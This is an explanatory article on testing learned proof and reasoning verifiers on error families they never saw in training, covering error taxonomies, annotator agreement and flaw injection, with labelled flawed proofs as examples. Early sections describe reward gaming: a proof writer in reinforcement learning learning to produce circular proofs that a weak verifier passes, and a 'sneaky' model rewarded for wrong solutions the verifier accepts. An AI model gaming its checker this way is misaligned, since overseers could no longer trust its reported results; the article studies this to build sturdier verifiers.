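# Leave-one-error-family-out evaluation of learned reasoning and proof verifiers

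## What a learned verifier does and what the held-out test asks

A learned verifier is a model trained to judge whether a piece of reasoning or a proof is correct. Most work on these verifiers concerns mathematics, where language models now write long proofs faster than people can check them. Developers train a verifier on examples of sound and flawed reasoning, but any collection of flawed examples lacks some kinds of mistake. Leave-one-error-family-out evaluation measures how well a verifier does on a kind of mistake missing from its training. The evaluator sorts mistakes into families, trains the verifier on all but one, and tests it on the family left out.

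### Kinds of verifier

The simplest kind of learned verifier, an outcome verifier, takes a problem and a proposed solution and estimates only whether the final answer is right. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea, for word problems, to Karl Cobbe and colleagues (2021). Training labels are easy to produce where an answer key exists, because a program can compare each answer with the key. The drawback, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a score on the answer doesn't show which step caused the success or failure.

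A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Training one requires a label for every step, which is expensive when people supply the labels. PRM800K, a dataset that Hunter Lightman and colleagues built in 2023, needed about 800,000 of them. A generative verifier writes out its checks before giving a verdict, either for a whole solution or step by step. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares these formats. Its outcome model answers one yes-or-no question about the final answer. Its PRM marks each step correct or incorrect and then gives an overall yes or no, and another version writes a rationale before each mark.

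A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, and it is correct only if every step follows from the ones before. The verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained therefore reads a theorem and a numbered proof, writes its reasoning, labels every step and gives a verdict on the whole. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a coarser output. It summarises the problems it finds in a proof, then assigns a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A verifier can correctly reject a proof without finding its flaw. In this set-up, a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right low score earned full reward even if the faults it described did not exist, so Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a second model to review the verifier's written analyses.

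### Uses, and the cost of a missed flaw

One use of a verifier is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N attempts at a problem and the verifier picks one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tried this on 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with about 33 human-graded proofs for each. Given 16 proofs to choose from, their verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random pick. A verifier trained with the same recipe on PRM800K reached 33.2%. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all the proofs, although human graders had passed only about 30%, so its picks were close to random.

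Learned verifiers are also used to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. The proof assistant Lean can mechanically check any proof written in its formal language, but translating an informal proof into that language is hard. Without a translation, someone has to read the proof or rely on a learned verifier.

New kinds of flaw are most worrying when a verifier is used for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Shao and colleagues used their verifier's score as the reward for a proof writer. Using a lot of computation on each problem, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. But this method also rewards flawed proofs that the verifier mistakenly passes.

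Suppose a verifier cannot recognise a circular argument. The proof writer makes a batch of attempts at a hard problem, and one is circular. The verifier passes it, and it earns the same reward as a real proof, so the next batch contains more like it. If the problem is too hard for the proof writer to solve, the circular attempt may be the only one that earns a reward. In this way, a flaw too rare to appear in the verifier's training data can become common in the proofs it has to judge. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and similarly concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model in training can learn to trigger the error.

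Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, measured the drift directly. Their proof writer produced formal Lean proofs, and a learned evaluator predicted whether Lean would accept each one. Lean supplied the reward for the roughly 43% of attempts that it finished checking in time, and the evaluator supplied the rest. The evaluator's false acceptance rate, the share of invalid proofs it passed, rose from 17.8% at training step 25 to 25.7% at step 125 and 28.9% at step 250. Two weaker evaluators had rates of 74.1% and 99.6% by step 250.

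These numbers do not show which flaws grew. The drift did not ruin the main run either. The finished proof writer solved 62.2% of a standard problem set on the first try, compared with 62.4% for one rewarded by Lean alone. But Lean was available to correct the evaluator on a good share of the attempts, and a proof in ordinary prose has no such check. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that in training on natural-language proofs, the grader's errors become part of the objective. It cites a case in which repeated proof refinement settled on a wrong solution that both the solver and the grader judged essentially correct.

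The same worry arises when someone tries to fool the verifier. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a "sneaky" model earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

### One claim and four flawed proofs

An error family is a category of flaw defined by what is wrong with the reasoning. Published taxonomies divide errors differently, but four families recur. A single school-level claim can illustrate all four: |x + 1/x| is at least 2 for every nonzero real number x.

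Here is a correct proof. The square of a real number is never negative, so (x − 1/x)² ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives x² − 2 + 1/x² ≥ 0, and adding 4 to both sides gives x² + 2 + 1/x² ≥ 4. The left-hand side is now (x + 1/x)². Taking square roots gives |x + 1/x| ≥ 2.

A calculation slip can make the proof shorter. If someone expands (x + 1/x)² as x² + 4 + 1/x², the square must be more than 4 because x² and 1/x² are positive, so |x + 1/x| is at least 2. The middle term should be 2, twice the product of x and 1/x. The slip shows at x = 1, where the square is 4 but the incorrect expansion gives 6.

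An unjustified step leaves out the part that needed proving. For example, a proof might include the sentence "The minimum of |x + 1/x| is clearly at x = ±1, where the value is 2, so the claim holds." The sentence is true, but it uses "clearly" in place of showing that no other x gives a smaller value, which is where nearly all the difficulty lies.

A circular argument starts from the claim it is meant to prove. Suppose |x + 1/x| ≥ 2, which is the claim. Squaring both sides gives x² + 2 + 1/x² ≥ 4, hence x² − 2 + 1/x² ≥ 0, which is (x − 1/x)² ≥ 0. Since this is true, the argument concludes that the claim is true. But it shows only that the claim implies a true statement, and false statements can do that too. For example, squaring both sides of 1 = −1 gives 1 = 1. *How to Think Like a Mathematician* (2009), a guide for undergraduates, calls assuming what had to be proved probably the most common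 mistake in proofs, and lists arguing from the claim to something true as a similar error.

A misapplied lemma is a sound result used where its conditions fail. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab) for nonnegative numbers a and b. The flawed proof sets a = x and b = 1/x, whose product is 1, and gets (x + 1/x)/2 ≥ 1. It concludes that x + 1/x ≥ 2 and that the claim follows. This works for positive x, but the inequality does not apply to negative x, and at x = −1 it would give −1 ≥ 1. The proof therefore doesn't cover negative x, which is easy to fix by applying the inequality to |x| and 1/|x| instead.

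All four proofs reach the claim, which is true, so a check of the final statement passes all four along with the correct proof. Checking each line by substituting numbers exposes the slip at x = 1 and the misapplied lemma at x = −1. It finds no error in the unjustified proof or in the circular one, whose lines are roughly those of the correct proof in reverse order. A verifier could therefore become very good at catching slips by recomputing each line, but this would not help it detect circularity.

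Flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer is common outside constructed examples too. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the earliest error in solutions by open models of the time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% on grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% on the harder MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Newer models will have different rates, but the pattern explains why checking only the final answer is a poor substitute for reading the steps.

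### The held-out test

With the four families above, the test takes four training runs. In one, the evaluator removes every circular argument from the training data and trains the verifier on correct proofs, slips, unjustified steps and misapplied lemmas. The evaluator uses circular arguments, the held-out family, only for testing. The next run puts them back and removes another family, and so on until each family has been held out once. Every test set also needs correct proofs, because without them a useless verifier that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

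Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) use a compact version of this design in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They planted five types of error in chains of arithmetic, including results off by one, results ten times too large and answers in the wrong unit. They trained a detector on four types, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each type had been held out once. The logic of the split is the same as for the verifiers described here, but those read the solution as text, while this detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations.

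Evaluators hold out a known error family as a stand-in for the families nobody has listed, which they cannot test directly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues concede that their flawed proofs, which are the mistakes of a few Claude models, may cover a narrower range of errors than a proof verifier should detect. Provers do make other kinds of errors. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing proofs on open problems, reports that models sometimes subtly changed the problem, for instance by altering a quantifier or proving a special case, and presented the result as a proof of the original. A proof of the example claim that opened with "let x be positive" and then used the inequality of means correctly would have this flaw. Its reasoning would contain no slip, gap, circle or misapplied lemma, but it would prove a different claim.

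An error family is "held out" only from the verifier's own training. The underlying language model's pretraining text almost certainly included circular arguments and warnings against them, so a verifier that rejects circular proofs may have been able to do so before verifier training. The evaluator therefore also has to test the untrained baseline, which is the same model before that training.

Several more familiar evaluations look similar to the held-out test but measure something different. Many benchmarks, for example, report accuracy separately for each kind of error. If the verifier was trained on all of those kinds, a high score on circular arguments shows that it can learn to catch them from examples, but not whether it would catch them without those examples.

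A test on new problems may still contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training data. LeanPRM-Bench, the test set that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released, contains 200 theorems absent from their training data. But the same pipeline and the same Claude models produced the proofs in both sets, so the verifier sees familiar kinds of error in new theorems. Goel and colleagues distinguished generalization to new problems from generalization to new kinds of error by running a separate control in which they held out whole problems.

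Harder problems raise a separate difficulty. Zheng and colleagues found that the PRMs available in 2024 typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. A verifier can fail on such problems because it cannot follow the mathematics, even if it has seen every type of error in them many times. The held-out test can use only easy problems. The circular proof about |x + 1/x| requires only school algebra, and a verifier might follow every line and still accept it.

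## Sorting errors into families

Before an evaluator can hold out circular arguments, someone has to decide which flawed proofs are circular. A definition that is too narrow leaves similar errors in the training data, which makes the test too easy. If the definition is too broad, holding out the family removes a large, mixed part of the training data, and a low score on that family could have many causes.

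### Starting from logic or from failures

Errors can be sorted by which requirement of a sound argument they break. The premises must be true, the rules must lead from truths to truths, and the steps must be carried out correctly. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *LOCAL COHERENCE OR GLOBAL VALIDITY?*, built a scheme like this from first-order logic, a standard formal language for stating facts and deriving others from them. Their scheme has four categories and covers grade-school word problems. A false premise is a misreading of the problem or an assumption the problem doesn't support. A false rule is a wrong formula, a bad inference or the omission of a necessary step. A calculator error is wrong arithmetic, and a format error is a final answer in the wrong form.

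One way to form error families is to read many failures and group the ones that look alike. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists such groups for language models: assuming what needs to be proved, testing small cases instead of giving a general argument, adding assumptions to the problem, and inventing plausible theorems. These groups are based on errors that models actually make, but they may overlap or miss some errors. Samineni and colleagues object to three earlier schemes on both grounds.

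They designed their own categories to be mutually exclusive, but some solutions still fit more than one. In an example from their labelling instructions, a problem gives 8 solar systems for every planet. The response repeats that number and then multiplies the 20 planets by 9. The official label is "false premise", though a reader could just as well call the error a slip.

### Published schemes

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, divided errors much more finely, into nine categories in three groups. Each category is named for what a good PRM should be sensitive to, so the "non-circular logic" category contains circular logic. Their benchmark for PRMs has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. They built it by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a chosen kind of flaw, with a separate prompt for each kind.

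| Group | Category | The flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | A step that the solution does not need |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step before going on |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A "counterfactual" statement, one that contradicts established fact |
| Soundness | Step consistency | A step that contradicts another step |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | A result that is valid elsewhere but not here |
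| Soundness | Confidence invariance | A false statement made with unwarranted certainty |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing premise or condition |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement that still looks right |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | None; these are different correct solutions to one problem |

The first eight categories have about 750 problems each. The last has 165 and tests whether a PRM accepts unfamiliar but correct solutions, so it is not an error family.

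*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses only two error types. A math error is a mistake in arithmetic or algebra, a wrongly applied formula or an invalid implication. A consistency error is a conflict with the question, an earlier step or an established constraint. The paper's verifier, PathFinder-PRM, reads each step twice. On the first pass, it predicts whether the step contains each type of error. On the second, it receives those two predictions along with the step and outputs the probability that the step is correct, which is used as the step's score.

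Most of the roughly 400,000 training examples came from PRM800K, whose annotators marked steps as good, neutral or wrong but didn't record the kind of error, so a language model supplied the type. To see whether the distinction helped, Pala and colleagues trained another version that predicted only whether a step contained any error. It averaged 67.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 69.5 for the version with two types, and scored 67.3 on PRMBench, compared with 67.7. Training with separate types therefore helped somewhat, but this doesn't show that the two types take different skills to catch, which a held-out test needs.

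For full proofs, the most useful scheme comes from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, who studied proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. It has four groups and ten types:

- **Strategy-level errors.** The model sets out to disprove a true statement (wrong proof intent), or solves a different problem from the one given (problem misinterpretation). One proof replaced the condition |x| > M with x > M and so lost half the cases.
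- **Assumption errors.** The model adds a condition that the problem does not contain (unjustified assumption), or uses a theorem without meeting its conditions (theorem misapplication).
- **Reasoning errors.** These are unjustified logical leaps, circular reasoning, false mathematical statements and computational errors.
- **Structural errors.** The proof omits a necessary case or derivation (incomplete argument), or points to the wrong earlier step (citation error).

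Kong and colleagues used the scheme to sort 94 failed proofs by GPT-5.5 and 177 by a weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B. In each set, 13 failures fitted none of the ten types.

For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students classified flawed solutions to the 204 competition problems in the MathOlympiadEval dataset. They used five types: solution by guess, circular reasoning, inequality manipulation errors, calculation errors, and logical fallacies. Solution by guess includes generalising from a few examples, and "logical fallacies" covers flawed reasoning that doesn't fit the other types.

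Some proof graders instead divide errors into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, which are steps that may well be true but that the proof does not adequately support. Alongside their ten types, Kong and colleagues similarly separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole proof, from recoverable ones, which need only a small correction or a little more explanation.

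### Where the four example flaws land

These schemes divide the errors in the four flawed proofs of |x + 1/x| ≥ 2 differently. The table gives the closest category for each proof.

| Scheme | Calculation slip | Unjustified step | Circular argument | Misapplied lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, PRMBench | Empirical soundness | Prerequisite sensitivity, loosely | No match | Domain consistency |
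| Pala and colleagues, PathFinder-PRM | Math error | Unclear | No match | Math or consistency error |
| Kong and colleagues, ten types | Computational error | Unjustified logical leap | Circular reasoning | Theorem misapplication |
| Guo and colleagues, MathOlympiadEval | Calculation error | Solution by guess or logical fallacy | Circular reasoning | Inequality manipulation error |
| Samineni and colleagues, four categories | Calculator error or false rule | False rule | No match | False rule |
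| Critical error or justification gap | Critical error | Justification gap | Disputed | Critical error, though easy to repair |

The worst mismatch is in the column for circular arguments. Kong and colleagues and Guo and colleagues use "circular" in the ordinary sense, for an argument that assumes its conclusion. Song and colleagues use it for a kind of redundancy. A PRMBench-style loop in the correct proof would subtract 4 from both sides of x² + 2 + 1/x² ≥ 4, then add it back. Every line would be true and the proof would still work. If a verifier caught such loops without having been trained on them, that would show that it can detect redundant steps, but not whether it can detect a proof that assumes its conclusion.

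Pala and colleagues treat circularity similarly. Their labelling instructions put it under "simplicity and optimality", separate from both error types, and describe it as reaching a conclusion that the solution has already established. The |x + 1/x| proof does not fit "false premise" in the four-category scheme, although that looks like the natural category for a circular argument, because its premise is the claim itself, which is true.

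Guo and colleagues have no category for misapplied lemmas, so the flawed proof counts as an inequality error only because its lemma is an inequality. Misusing a theorem about prime numbers is the same kind of mistake, but it would count as a logical fallacy. Holding out "inequality manipulation errors" would therefore test a verifier partly on a mathematical topic, not only on a kind of error.

Only the ten-type scheme gives each of the four flaws its own label, and even there some flaws fit more than one. The slip, a wrong expansion of (x + 1/x)², is a computational error, but Kong and colleagues also count an incorrect formula as a false mathematical statement. The misapplied lemma left out negative x, so it also fits their definition of an incomplete argument.

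### How broad a family should be

Goel and colleagues used narrow families when they tested a detector on held-out types of arithmetic error, so its training always included some numerical mistakes. The five types differ on the surface, but redoing the calculation exposes most of them. A verifier that learned to recompute from some types would therefore probably catch the others. That would be a real finding about numerical slips, but calling it generalisation across five families of reasoning error would be misleading.

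One of the earlier schemes that Samineni and colleagues compare has nine labels, including calculation errors, counting errors, unit conversion errors, wrong operators and wrong values copied from the problem. Holding out each label in turn would require nine tests, and more than half would measure roughly the same thing.

Very broad families fail for other reasons. Logical fallacies make up 59.8% of the flawed solutions in MathOlympiadEval, and guesses another 34.1%. Holding out logical fallacies would remove most of the flawed examples, and the loss of data alone could damage the verifier. The category also has no common content, since Guo and colleagues defined it as whatever the other four leave out. Circular reasoning, inequality errors and calculation errors together make up only about 6%, which is at most a dozen examples in a set of 204 solutions.

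Grouping errors by what a reader must do to catch them gives families a more useful breadth. For a slip, the reader redoes the calculation. For an unjustified step, the reader looks for the reason behind a line and judges whether it is enough. For a circular argument, the reader traces what each line depends on and checks whether any line relies on the claim being proved. For a misapplied lemma, the reader recalls the lemma's conditions and compares them with the case at hand. These are four different checks, so a verifier that learned three of them would not automatically be able to do the fourth.

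### Overlapping families and multiple flaws

When error families overlap, a verifier trained without one family still sees much of the same flaw in the others. Song and colleagues, for example, define both domain inconsistency and overconfident error as special types of counterfactual statement. If an evaluator holds out the overconfident errors, the training data still contains many false statements expressed less confidently. If the evaluator holds out the counterfactual statements instead, both special types stay in the training data.

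A worked example in *PRMBENCH* is labelled "counterfactual" but contains errors that fit several other families. The problem asks for a product of four terms, and the rewritten solution starts by correctly reducing it to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8). It then introduces the formula for the *sum* of two sines. The formula is a true identity, and the next two lines apply it correctly, but it doesn't help with a product, so redundancy and domain inconsistency would both fit. The solution then makes a calculation error, evaluating the sum as √2 when it is about 1.31. Finally, it abandons the sum and states the right answer, 1/8, with no derivation, which is an unjustified step. Because the official label is "counterfactual", holding out any of the other families by label would leave this example in training.

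Natural errors also come in groups. One geometry solution in MathOlympiadEval is labeled "calculation errors", and the explanation points to its last step, which simplifies 5(x − 3)/(x − 5) to 3. That is false for every x the problem allows. The solution also makes an earlier mistake when a formula needs the height of corner B, which it had placed at (3, 4), and it uses 0 instead of 4. This puts corner C on the line that bisects the angle at A, which is impossible in a triangle. The last step looks more like a guess at the answer than a slip, since nothing in the algebra leads to 3.

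Guo and colleagues record one primary error type per solution, though one of their published cases has two, "Logical Fallacies/Calculation Errors". A single label makes errors easy to count but is risky for a held-out test. Suppose a proof contains both a slip and a circular argument but is labeled only "slip". When the evaluator removes the circular family from the training data, this proof stays, so the verifier still trains on a circular argument. If the same proof is in a test set, a verifier could reject it for the slip without noticing the circular argument.

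Kong and colleagues use a better annotation procedure. Many datasets mark only the first error, but Kong's experts keep reading, because a model's proof often contains a minor slip before the fatal mistake. In one attempted proof that a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area, the experts marked a sign problem in step 5 as recoverable. The fatal error came in step 9, where the proof assumed without argument that a shortest curve exists. However, the experts did not have to record anything after the first fatal error. That is reasonable for ordinary grading, but in a held-out test, a circular step later in the proof could remain in the training data without a label.

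### Severity is a separate question

The split between critical errors and justification gaps mixes the type of error with its severity, so it does not cleanly divide errors into families. A missing reason can be trivial or the entire difficulty of the problem. The unjustified step in the |x + 1/x| example has the form of a gap, but it replaces most of the proof. Kong and colleagues could reasonably call it fatal, because their examples of fatal errors include an unjustified implication that is essential to the argument.

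Suppose an evaluator trains a verifier only on critical errors and then tests it on proofs with justification gaps. If the verifier accepts most of these proofs, it may be failing to detect the gaps, or it may be detecting them but treating them as too minor to reject the proof. The second failure is a matter of strictness, the verifier's overall tendency to reject, and changing the threshold might fix it.

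Datasets disagree about how flawed a proof can be and still count as correct. For one set of proofs marked out of 7, Mahdavi and colleagues count a 6 as correct, so a proof with a small flaw can still pass. Kong and colleagues treat a proof as fully correct only if it has no errors at all, even though they say that recoverable errors do not necessarily invalidate a proof. A proof with one notation slip could therefore be labeled correct in one dataset and flawed in the other. If an evaluator draws different error families from different datasets, the verifier's score will partly reflect which dataset's grading standard it learned.

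Severity therefore needs its own label, so that an evaluator can compare fatal slips with fatal gaps rather than a family of fatal errors with a family of minor ones.

### When graders disagree about a circular proof

The circular proof of |x + 1/x| ≥ 2 is a disputed case, because its steps are reversible and form a correct proof when read from bottom to top. Both sides of the claim are nonnegative, so squaring them can be undone, and the 4 that the proof subtracts can be added back.

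A generous grader may accept the proof, perhaps noting that the writer should have said the steps are reversible. A stricter one will reject it as written because it runs in the wrong direction. The definitions from Kong and colleagues support both verdicts. Their examples of fatal errors include proving only one direction of an equivalence, as this proof does. But they define a recoverable error as one that extra justification can repair without changing the strategy, and here one sentence would be enough.

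The dispute disappears if the absolute value is removed. The claim is then that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every nonzero real x, which is false, since x = −1 gives −2. The same argument still seems to work, because one can assume the claim, square both sides, subtract 4, and get (x − 1/x)² ≥ 0. But here the squaring step is not reversible, because (x + 1/x)² ≥ 4 also allows x + 1/x to be −2 or less. Adding a sentence about reversibility cannot fix this version, and every competent grader should reject it.

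Circular arguments with at least one irreversible step make a much cleaner family for a held-out test. Those with only reversible steps can go into a separate group. If they stay in the main test set, accepting one will count as a false acceptance, even though some mathematicians would accept it too.

### Measuring agreement

Definitions are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance. If p is the observed share of agreement and e is the share expected by chance, then

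κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators independently label 100 flawed proofs as either circular or unjustified:

| | B: circular | B: unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| **A: circular** | 30 | 15 |
| **A: unjustified** | 5 | 50 |

The two annotators agree on 80 proofs, so p = 0.80. Annotator A says "circular" 45% of the time and annotator B 35% of the time. By chance they would both say "circular" on 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.1575 of the proofs and both say "unjustified" on 0.55 × 0.65 = 0.3575. Adding these gives e = 0.515, so κ = 0.285 / 0.485, or about 0.59. Many researchers would want at least 0.6, although any cut-off is a convention.

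Kappa is most useful for rare families, where raw agreement can be high even if annotators seldom agree on which proofs belong to the family. Suppose two annotators each label 5 of 100 proofs circular but agree on only one of those. They also agree that 91 proofs are not circular, so their raw agreement is 92%. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. These annotators do not share a definition of circularity, and a held-out result that relied on their labels would mean very little. An evaluator should therefore calculate kappa for each family as well as for the whole scheme.

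The published agreement figures mostly measure whether reviewers accept a category they are shown, not whether they would choose it independently. Song and colleagues had five volunteers check 10% of PRMBench, and over 92% of the items passed as reasonable. The volunteers judged whether each rewritten solution was plausible, wrong and suitable for its assigned category. This is easier than choosing a category without help, and an item that suits its assigned category may suit another equally well. Guo and colleagues put each annotation through three rounds of review, each with a different expert. This should catch mistakes, but a reviewer who starts from an existing label is not judging independently.

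Kong and colleagues report 96.7% agreement between human experts and a language model that scores verifiers' outputs. The model was given the expert annotations, so the figure shows that it can compare a verifier's answer with them. Kong and colleagues do not report agreement between the annotators. Pala and colleagues do not compare their model-generated error types with human ones.

In the comparison from Samineni and colleagues, which is closer to what a held-out test needs, GPT-4o's error tags matched human labels only 57.8% of the time. The set had 25 responses for each of the four error types and 100 with no error, so a tagger that always answered "no error" would have matched half. Format errors contributed to the low agreement because GPT-4o often lost them when it translated the solutions into logic. Newer models may do better, but being able to solve the problems doesn't mean a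 model can sort errors reliably.

Human labels of whether a proof is correct are noisy. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that those in the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of graded proofs, are about 90.4% accurate. Labels for error families are unlikely to be more accurate, because deciding why a proof is wrong is harder than deciding whether it is wrong.

### Choosing families for a held-out test

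An evaluator can turn all this into a procedure that takes place before any training.

1. **Define each family by the check that catches it.** Write one or two sentences on what a reader must do to find the flaw, and add examples that fall just inside and just outside the definition.
2. **Merge families that need the same check.** Wrong signs, wrong units and wrong sums usually belong together. Keep the finer labels for later analysis, but hold them out as one family.
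3. **Label every flaw.** Record the step, kind and severity of each one, including flaws that come after a fatal error.
4. **Have two people label a trial set independently.** Include correct proofs, and don't show the annotators which flaw anyone intended to insert. Calculate kappa for each family, discuss the disagreements, revise the definitions, and repeat with fresh examples.
5. **Test the pairs that look too similar.** Merge a pair if people cannot separate it, or if one check catches both.
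6. **Count the clean examples.** Of the 271 failed proofs that Kong and colleagues sorted, 15 were circular and only 3 misapplied a theorem. Natural errors at those rates would not fill a test set, so the evaluator may need many more proofs or a supply of injected errors.
7. **Fix the definitions, and keep them out of the verifier's prompt.** When Guo and colleagues added a list of common errors to a prompt, QwQ-32B's score for finding flawed solutions rose from 52.9 to 66.7 with no further training. That list included circular reasoning. A verifier with such a prompt has received a description of the held-out family, even if it has seen no examples.

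The similarity test in step 5 has two parts. In the first, the evaluator mixes about 50 examples from each of the two families, and two annotators sort them using only the definitions. A low kappa means the border between the families is unclear. In the worked example above, a kappa of 0.59 would be a reason to rewrite the definitions of "circular" and "unjustified" and try again. If the second attempt is no better, the evaluator should merge the families or hold them out together.

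Annotators may easily separate two families even though one skill catches both, so in the second part of the test, someone applies the check for one family to examples of the other and counts how many flaws it finds. The slip and the misapplied lemma from the |x + 1/x| proofs would fail this part because substituting numbers exposes both. A verifier trained on slips could catch the misapplied lemma by plugging in a negative number, without checking the lemma's conditions.

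The remedy is to choose misapplied lemmas that lead to true statements. For example, a theorem of calculus guarantees that a continuous function reaches a maximum on an interval that includes its endpoints. Suppose a proof cites it to show that x(1 − x) reaches a maximum for 0 < x < 1. The theorem does not apply, because this interval leaves out its endpoints. But the function does reach a maximum, at x = 1/2, so substituting values will not reveal a false line. Catching the error requires checking the theorem's conditions.

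Using a verifier to measure how similar two error families are would defeat the purpose of the held-out test, which is meant to detect improvement on an unseen family. If an evaluator trained a verifier on one family and merged in every other family on which it improved, only pairs without such improvement would remain separate.

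## Producing and labelling flawed examples

Once the error families are defined, an evaluator needs enough examples of each to train and test a verifier. The evaluator can insert flaws into correct solutions, collect mistakes made by people or models, or run proofs through a proof assistant such as Lean and keep those that fail. Inserted flaws are easy to produce and can fill almost any family, but they may not look like real mistakes. Natural errors are realistic, but experts have to sort them, and the rare families have very few examples. Lean can label thousands of proofs without human help, but it shows only where a proof fails, not what kind of flaw it has.

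### Injecting flaws into correct solutions

PRMBench used a model to rewrite whole solutions. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) instead injects a flaw into one chosen step. It uses six error types, most of which can be injected only into some steps. For instance, a step that just multiplies two numbers can't be given a factual error about the world, because it mentions no such fact.

| Type | What the original step must contain | The injected flaw | Successful injections |
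|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | A detail from the problem | Changes that detail | 88% |
| Logical inconsistency | A result from an earlier step | Misquotes that result | 92% |
| Instruction inconsistency | No published rule | Answers a different question | 96% |
| Calculation error | A calculation or formula | Gets it wrong | 98% |
| Factual inconsistency | A real-world fact | Contradicts that fact | 92% |
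| Fabrication | No published rule | Invents a fact or source | 100% |

A language model first reads the solution up to a given step and decides whether the flaw can be introduced there. If it can, a model receives the problem, the correct steps before that point, instructions for one error type and two worked demonstrations, then writes the next step with the flaw in it. Li and colleagues sampled 700 solutions each from GSM8K and MATH and expanded each sample to 12,000 examples, divided equally among six error types. They used the open model Llama-3-70B because they estimated that stronger commercial models would cost over $400 for 12,000 examples, or about three cents each.

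The success rates are high in a hand check of 50 examples per type, but each of these flaws fits in a single step. A circular argument may not, because each of its lines can look correct by itself. To inject one, the writer has to rebuild the whole proof around the assumed conclusion.

Li and colleagues then trained six separate PRMs, each to detect one type of error. They never tested a detector on an error type missing from its training. The closest they came was to remove one detector at a time and let the other five choose among 64 candidate answers to each problem. On MATH, accuracy fell from 58% to 53% without the calculation detector, and to between 54% and 56% when one of the others was removed instead. The experiment did not measure whether the other five detectors could recognise a calculation error.

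### Checking that the requested error appeared

A model asked for a particular error may produce a different one, or solve the problem correctly. In *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, Yang and Li (2026) measured how often this happens with five types of student error: careless slips, knowledge gaps, misconceptions, wrong choices of method, and "structural blindness" (failing to see how the parts of a problem interact). In a pilot, GPT-5 was asked to write one wrong answer of each type for each of 20 questions. Yang and Li judged that 18 of the 100 answers missed the requested type, including 10 of the 20 for structural blindness. GPT-5, judging the same answers, reported only 8 misses, 4 of them for structural blindness. A model that checks its own injected errors can therefore overlook more than half of the mismatches.

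The full system has a generator, which writes the flawed answer, and an examiner, which accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the generator tries again. Some versions also show the generator the correct final answer or the examiner's reasons. An answer counted as a success if it was wrong, had the requested type and did not claim ignorance.

Across nine versions of the system and three sets of models, success rates ranged from 50% to 71%. Slips, misconceptions and wrong methods had the highest rates, averaging between 77% and 92%. Structural blindness ranged from 30% to 75%, and knowledge gaps from 0% to 35%. The figures for knowledge gaps are low partly because a model imitating someone who lacks a fact tends to write "I'm not sure", which counted as a failure. Without that scoring rule, seven of the versions averaged between 71% and 83%, depending on the models.

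The examiner's judgment did little to raise the share of usable drafts. In one comparison, 62 of 100 finished drafts were usable. The GPT-5 examiner kept 92 of them, of which 65% were usable. A stricter examiner based on GPT-4o, working on another set with 62 usable drafts, kept only 38, of which 66% were usable. These numbers are provisional because one author did all the labelling and knew which type each answer was supposed to show. Retries also increase token use. In a larger run with up to five attempts per example, the median example used about 15,000 tokens (word fragments), and one in twenty used more than 63,000.

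Checking labels with a second model worked better on a narrower task. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) injected 28 kinds of error into theorem statements written in Lean. A second model then labelled each altered statement again, and the team kept only those with a confirmed category, which left 52,521 of the 56,673 statements that compiled. In a hand check of 200, 98% had the right label. But a formal statement is short and precise, so a small change to it is probably much easier to classify than a flaw in a long proof.

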